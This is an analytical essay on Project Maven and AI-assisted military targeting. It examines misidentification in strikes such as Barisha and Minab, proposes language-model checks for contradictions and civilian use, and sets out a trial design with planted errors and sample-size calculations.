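Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a narrower claim than the headline suggests. The figures support that conclusion, but they depend on Airwars' count, since US Africa Command maintained that there had been only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020).

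A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The records needed for this comparison may not exist. An official had said that Maven helped find targets for a wave of strikes in February 2024. When Airwars asked about a student killed in Iraq during that wave, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was among those the official meant.

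Strike outcomes are also becoming harder to measure. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that in 2025 Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

### The van at Barisha

Shabibi's article opens with a strike in which Maven reportedly did make a difference. On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most surveillance focused on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. This detail became public only with Manson's book in 2026.

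The attack killed two of the three men in the van, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand. Barakat says they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The Pentagon maintains that they were combatants who ignored warning shots.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) is based on the military's own assessment, which NPR obtained by suing. At 11:26 p.m. the troops saw the van turn onto the road towards the compound and watched it drive 165 metres. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van and hit it when it kept going. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

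The software correctly detected a vehicle. Within about a minute, people judged it hostile because it was approaching and did not stop. That was weak evidence, since a van whose driver had no idea what was happening would do the same. Larry Lewis, whose studies of civilian casualties are cited earlier, told NPR that he would call this misidentification.

Better detection can therefore produce more misidentifications if people do not also get more time and information to judge what it finds. It is harder to say what would have happened without Maven. The van was heading towards American troops a few hundred metres away, who might have seen it moments later and fired with even less time to think. Maven may also have given them the minute they had to think.

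The review afterwards did little to establish who the men were. A pilot had reported secondary explosions suggesting weapons on board, but the assessment could not establish what the explosions were. An analyst recommended a secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were fighters, but Central Command later found no record of one. The military didn't interview Barakat. It also counted the lack of metadata in photographs of the van, which would show when and where they were taken, against the claim. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by an Airwars employee, says the reviewers of earlier claims appear never to have asked for metadata, and that social media companies strip it out automatically. A second review followed NPR's reporting, but the Pentagon never released the results.

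### How well Maven recognised objects

Published accuracy figures for Maven's image recognition are old and vary widely with the setting. In its first field trial, in the Middle East in December 2017, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and several updates, according to UAS Vision. According to Bot Mutiny's account of Manson's book, the first generation of models was less than 30% accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps.

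The figures are hard to compare. A model that misses half the trucks and one that labels rocks as trucks might both score 50%, but only the second creates false targets. The models have presumably improved a great deal since, but no current figures are public. The figures also don't measure identification in the sense that matters to the law, since software with 100% accuracy would still have reported only a van at Barisha.

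### Whether speed leaves time for checking

Supporters of Maven argue that speed helps checking by relieving analysts of drudgery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project in its first years, said in 2026 that before such tools his profession spent about 97% of its time collecting data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. By that estimate, a file that took ten hours included about 18 minutes of analysis.

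The argument is stronger than critics usually allow. If software did all the collecting, the same staff could produce ten times as many files and still spend an hour analyzing each one, over three times as long as before. Analysis time per file would fall below its old level only if volume rose more than 33-fold.

The military also advertises the software as a way to need fewer people. If 20 staff do the work of 2,000, each target gets a hundredth of the staff time, so a file that took ten hours gets six minutes. Even if collecting now takes no time, that leaves only a third of the previous 18 minutes for checking. Both original figures are rough and come from different settings, so the exact ratio means little. But a command can't use the same saved hours both to check files and to reduce staff.

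Fusing data saves time for the analysts who build the files. It saves much less for the lawyers and vetting agencies, whose work begins when a file is finished and who now receive many more files. To keep review from falling behind, commanders would have to move some of the freed analysts into review or cap nominations at what reviewers can handle.

Extra time is useful only if reviewers spend it on information the software did not supply. An hour with the same merged database would not have revealed the school at Minab. Collecting information by hand was slow, but analysts had to search several separate systems, where they might have found a contradiction.

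According to Kraus, one member of the Maven team argued that the ten people killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed AI for drone video. That is possible, since software might have flagged the child that the people watching missed, and somebody might then have called off the strike. But they would not have learned from the software that Zemari Ahmadi worked for an aid organisation. To find that out, someone needed time to ask who he was and a reason to doubt what they already believed about him.

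Outsiders can't currently tell whether the military uses its new speed this way. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Manson told Hendrix that for anyone to judge, the military would need to disclose details such as how long it spends on each decision and how many different sources it uses to vet each target.

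## Where language models could reduce misidentification, and how to test it

If commanders used the hours that Maven saves to check nominations, language models could do much of the reading involved. In the most promising uses, the model searches for reasons to doubt a nomination. The break-even arithmetic showed that this is the safer direction. But a tool that only raises objections can still do harm if people treat a lack of objections as evidence that the target is sound.

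### Old records and contradictions

A warning that only says an entry is old is easy to bypass, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike. A model could read everything else on file about each old entry and flag the entries that other records contradict.

Suppose a list has 1,000 old entries, 20 of them wrong. An age alert flags all 1,000. A model that finds a contradiction in 70% of the wrong entries, and also flags 5% of the correct ones, flags 63 entries, of which 14 are wrong and 49 are correct. Only about 22% of its warnings are right, but a staff can order 63 new images far more easily than 1,000. The warnings would also give reviewers a reason to request the image-comparison software that Albergotti describes.

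The model can do this only if it can read all the databases, and some have never been linked to the official one. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in the target database, according to The Decoder. Linking the databases also creates a new source of error, because a model may attach a remark to the wrong building. The school in Minab and the naval base next door once formed a single compound, so an incorrect match could have removed the base from the target list and left the school on it.

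Someone also has to act on a contradiction once the model finds it. Kaine asked the defence secretary in July 2026 how staff must review a target after someone raises a concern about it. Without a review procedure, staff would ignore most of the additional contradictions that a better model found.

### Signs of civilian use

A search for civilian activity would address both the Minab error and the missing local knowledge in Uruzgan and Kabul. Palantir demonstrated a similar tool in June 2025, eight months before the Minab strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the tool, Collateral Concern Check, searches the area around a proposed target in data sets the customer selects, which always include the global no-strike list. Users also choose the search radius and how often to run the check.

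Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir's engineers want to add phone locations, recent social media images and reports from aid groups. Much of this material is in PDFs, videos and posts that nobody has time to review during targeting. A companion application can use AI to scan it for signs of civilians, and the user confirms or rejects each sign.

The check mainly looks for civilians near a target, but its search area includes the target itself. It would therefore have found the Minab school if one of the chosen data sets had included the school's website or business listing.

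David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations over Afghanistan, likes such tools but told the magazine they would not apply in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day and senior commanders in bunkers far from civilians. Minab is a good counterexample, since the school was a fixed site on a long target list in a fast campaign between states. Deception is a more convincing objection. An army that knows its enemy searches business listings can register a barracks as a clinic, and analysts who have been fooled a few times may discount listings for real clinics.

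These tools may also change what the law requires of an attacking force. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes a duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and it is hard to argue that a search taking seconds is infeasible.

### When the search finds nothing

In the example of 1,000 old entries, the model leaves 937 unmarked, of which six are wrong. The chance that an unmarked entry is wrong has fallen from 2% to about 0.6%. In likelihood ratios, finding nothing is 95% probable for a correct entry and 30% probable for a wrong one:

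> odds that the entry is right, after a clean result = 49 × 0.95/0.30 ≈ 155

That reassurance is justified on average, but not for every building. Suppose some entries are in villages with no websites, listings or recent reports, where the model objects to 5% of entries whether they are right or wrong. The ratio is then 0.95/0.95 = 1, so a clean result is no evidence that the entry is right. The screen would show the same clean result for a village school as for a well-documented barracks in a city.

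The display should therefore distinguish "recent information agrees with the record" from "there is no recent information". Otherwise a reviewer who would have looked at a satellite image may skip it, assuming the software has already checked. The display could also list the data sets searched and the date of the newest item about that place.

### Shared sources and innocent explanations

Tracing each claim to its origin would address the double counting in the House 9 file, and it could show whether a site's several revalidations all rest on one old entry. But a model can also wrongly merge independent reports. If two neighbours separately report children at a house, merging their reports halves the evidence against striking it. A partner service may also conceal its informant, so two reports with no known common source may still come from the same person. The tool therefore needs to be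 able to answer "origin unknown" as well as "same origin" or "independent", and analysts should not count a report of unknown origin as confirmation.

Having a language model argue for the civilian explanation is a response to the Kabul strike. The main danger is that analysts will learn to skip the argument if every file includes a fluent, generic paragraph about farmers and plumbers. They may also become more confident in their original judgment after dismissing a weak argument, as some studies of devil's advocacy found. One specific explanation, based on the original reports and paired with a way to test it, would be more useful.

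### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting in September 2026. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. Staff add more open-source information about civilian activity, and procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike are stronger.

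Most of these changes match known failures at Minab. Help with deciding a building's use is different, because it can support the case for targeting a building as well as raise doubts about it. If the software wrongly classified a building as military, that would look like one more confirmation.

Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst may learn from Maven that a building is a school while the official record continues to list it as a base, and a planner using another system will see only that record. The 2019 remark about the Minab school failed for much the same reason.

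The Yeshiva World's account gives no results for the new checks, such as how many targets they have flagged or how many flags were right, and it doesn't cover whether commanders can bypass the checks. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that bad data will cause deadly errors. In July, a group of senators had asked for the complete, unredacted investigation and a concrete plan in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Without the investigation, outsiders can't tell whether the changes address what went wrong.

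### A trial with known answers

A proper test would give analysts target files for which the researchers know the truth. Some could be past cases that investigators have settled. Researchers would need to restore each file to its state on the day of the decision and change the names and places, because a current model will have read about Minab and Kunduz. Settled cases are also an unusual sample, since somebody had to investigate them, so researchers should plant errors in other, sound files:

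| Planted error | Where an analyst could find it |
|---|---|
| A building's label is ten years old and wrong | A newer image, or a remark in a second database |
| One informant appears as three sources | The source notes |
| Two men with the same name share a file | Conflicting ages or villages |
| A single report explains the suspicious behaviour | That report, among 300 others |

Researchers would then assign analysts at random to one of three groups. The first would get the raw reports, the second a machine summary with links to the reports, and the third the same summary plus the model's strongest argument that the subject is a civilian. All three should have the same time per file. Because the third group would have more to read, researchers could replace the argument with a neutral passage of equal length in some of its files to test whether the argument itself makes the difference.

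The Australian experiment with trainee officers is a useful template because Dobos and colleagues defined the right decision in advance from the law and the rules of engagement. They also used some wrong labels, and a targeting trial should likewise include some summaries with a known mistake. Otherwise, an accurate language model would give researchers few chances to see how analysts handle a wrong summary.

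The trial should measure four outcomes:

- **Wrong nominations**, the share of civilian files that analysts put forward.
- **Missed targets**, the share of real targets that they reject. A group that rejected everything would have a perfect score on wrong nominations.
- **Calibration**, from a probability that each analyst writes down for each file. The usual score is the squared gap between that probability and the truth. Saying 90% costs 0.01 if the subject is a target and 0.81 if he is a civilian.
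- **Time**, including the time that analysts spend opening original reports.

Evaluators should also report results by type of file, since an average can hide low accuracy on some types. Military Times, citing Pentagon data published in 2024, reports that the accuracy of Maven's image recognition fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The accuracy of language models may likewise drop on files with few reports or poor translations.

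The model may change before the trial ends, as Maven's did within months in 2026. Testers could rerun the planted files, without human analysts, on every new version and repeat the full trial when the display or the analysts' task changes.

### How many files a trial needs

Suppose that 2% of approved and rejected files end as wrong nominations with raw reports, and that the model halves this to 1%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. For error rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of files needed in each group is then about

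> (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from those two choices. With 2% and 1%, this is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 files per group, and 6,900 for three groups.

Small trials will usually miss such a difference. A trial the size of the Australian experiment, split evenly among three groups, would have 324 decisions per group, with about six errors expected in one group and three in another. It would have less than a one in five chance of detecting the improvement. Dobos and colleagues warn against concluding from their null result that such tools would have no effect on a real battlefield.

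The number of files needed grows if each analyst reviews many of them, because an analyst who is careless with one file tends to be careless with others. With 20 files per analyst and a correlation of 0.05 between one person's decisions, a group needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many files, or about 4,500. Having every analyst work under all three conditions would reduce this problem, but someone who has read a few civilian explanations may start to think of them without help.

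Planted errors help much more. If 5% of files are wrong and analysts miss 40% of those, the overall error rate is 2%. If they miss 20%, it is 1%. That is the same improvement, but measured only on files known to be wrong it takes about 80 files per group:

> 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.2² ≈ 78

Researchers also need files without errors, to see whether the tool makes analysts reject real targets. Detecting a fall in correct approvals from 90% to 85% takes about 680 of these files per group. Adding the files with errors brings each group's total to 760, about one in ten of which contains an error. The test would need many error-free files anyway, because analysts who find an error in every second file will search harder than they would at work.

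This smaller design measures how well analysts catch the errors that researchers thought to plant. It can't show how common each error is in real target files, so it can't by itself predict how many misidentifications a command would avoid.

### Why strike records can't replace the trial

Many mistakes are never recorded, so a command could not reliably test the tool by introducing it and seeing whether recorded mistakes decline. When Admiral Cooper testified to senators about the war with Iran, Central Command had not investigated any allegation of civilian harm besides the Minab school, according to the Miami Herald.

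At least one other strike was a serious candidate for the official count of incidents. Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) describes a missile that killed 21 people at a gym in Lamerd two hours after the Minab strike, while a girls' volleyball team was practising. Central Command blamed an Iranian cruise missile, but video and physical evidence pointed to a new US missile. Whether or not that strike was a misidentification, including it would have raised the official count from one to two.

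Changes in how a command records misidentifications can easily hide a change in accuracy or be mistaken for one. Suppose 2% of strikes hit a misidentified target throughout, but cuts to civilian-harm staff reduce the share of these mistakes that the command recognises from 20% to 5%. The recorded rate falls from 0.4% to 0.1%, so software bought that year would appear to have prevented three quarters of the mistakes.

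There is also no comparison group. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms remains classified. Nobody learns the truth about most rejected nominations either, so the records would not show the real targets that a cautious tool rejected.

A command could estimate how much of its target database is wrong without conducting any strikes. It could draw 500 buildings at random and check each against new images and local sources. If ten were wrong, the true rate would probably be between about 1% and 3.6%, and that range would replace the invented figures used here for outdated entries. Running Maven's new checks on the same 500 would give a first measure of how many errors they find. This method would work much less well for people, because a new photograph seldom shows whether a man is a courier.

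### Standards and labels for machine-written analysis

US intelligence agencies already have rules against many of the mistakes that can appear in a summary. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. It also defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80%, "very likely" as 80–95% and "almost certain" as 95–99%.

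A model may follow the directive's form without serving its purpose, because it can add an alternative explanation and a "likely" to any text in seconds. When a person did this, the effort was some evidence of thought, though the experiments on structured techniques suggest this evidence was limited. The directive's numbers for words like "likely" are more useful because they make a model's use of those words testable.

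The directive was written for finished analysis by intelligence agencies. It is less clear how it applies to a database entry or a model's reply to a planner.

The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security barred agencies from using AI to identify whether civilians were present before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. It also barred reports based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader. Even if the framework still applies under the present administration, the word "solely" leaves a large gap, since an analyst who edits one sentence of a machine draft could argue that the report no longer needs a warning.

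The rules for responding to a disaster are also weak. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that nothing requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly after grave civilian harm. Any commander would find it hard to accept a pause across a whole campaign. Suspending one software function until it passes the planted-file test again would be much easier, but only if the command had already tested it.

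A useful label would mark which sentences a model wrote, name the model version, list the databases the model could read, and give the date when a person last checked the central claim against something other than the existing record. A general label such as "AI-assisted" would soon appear on almost every document and give readers no useful information.
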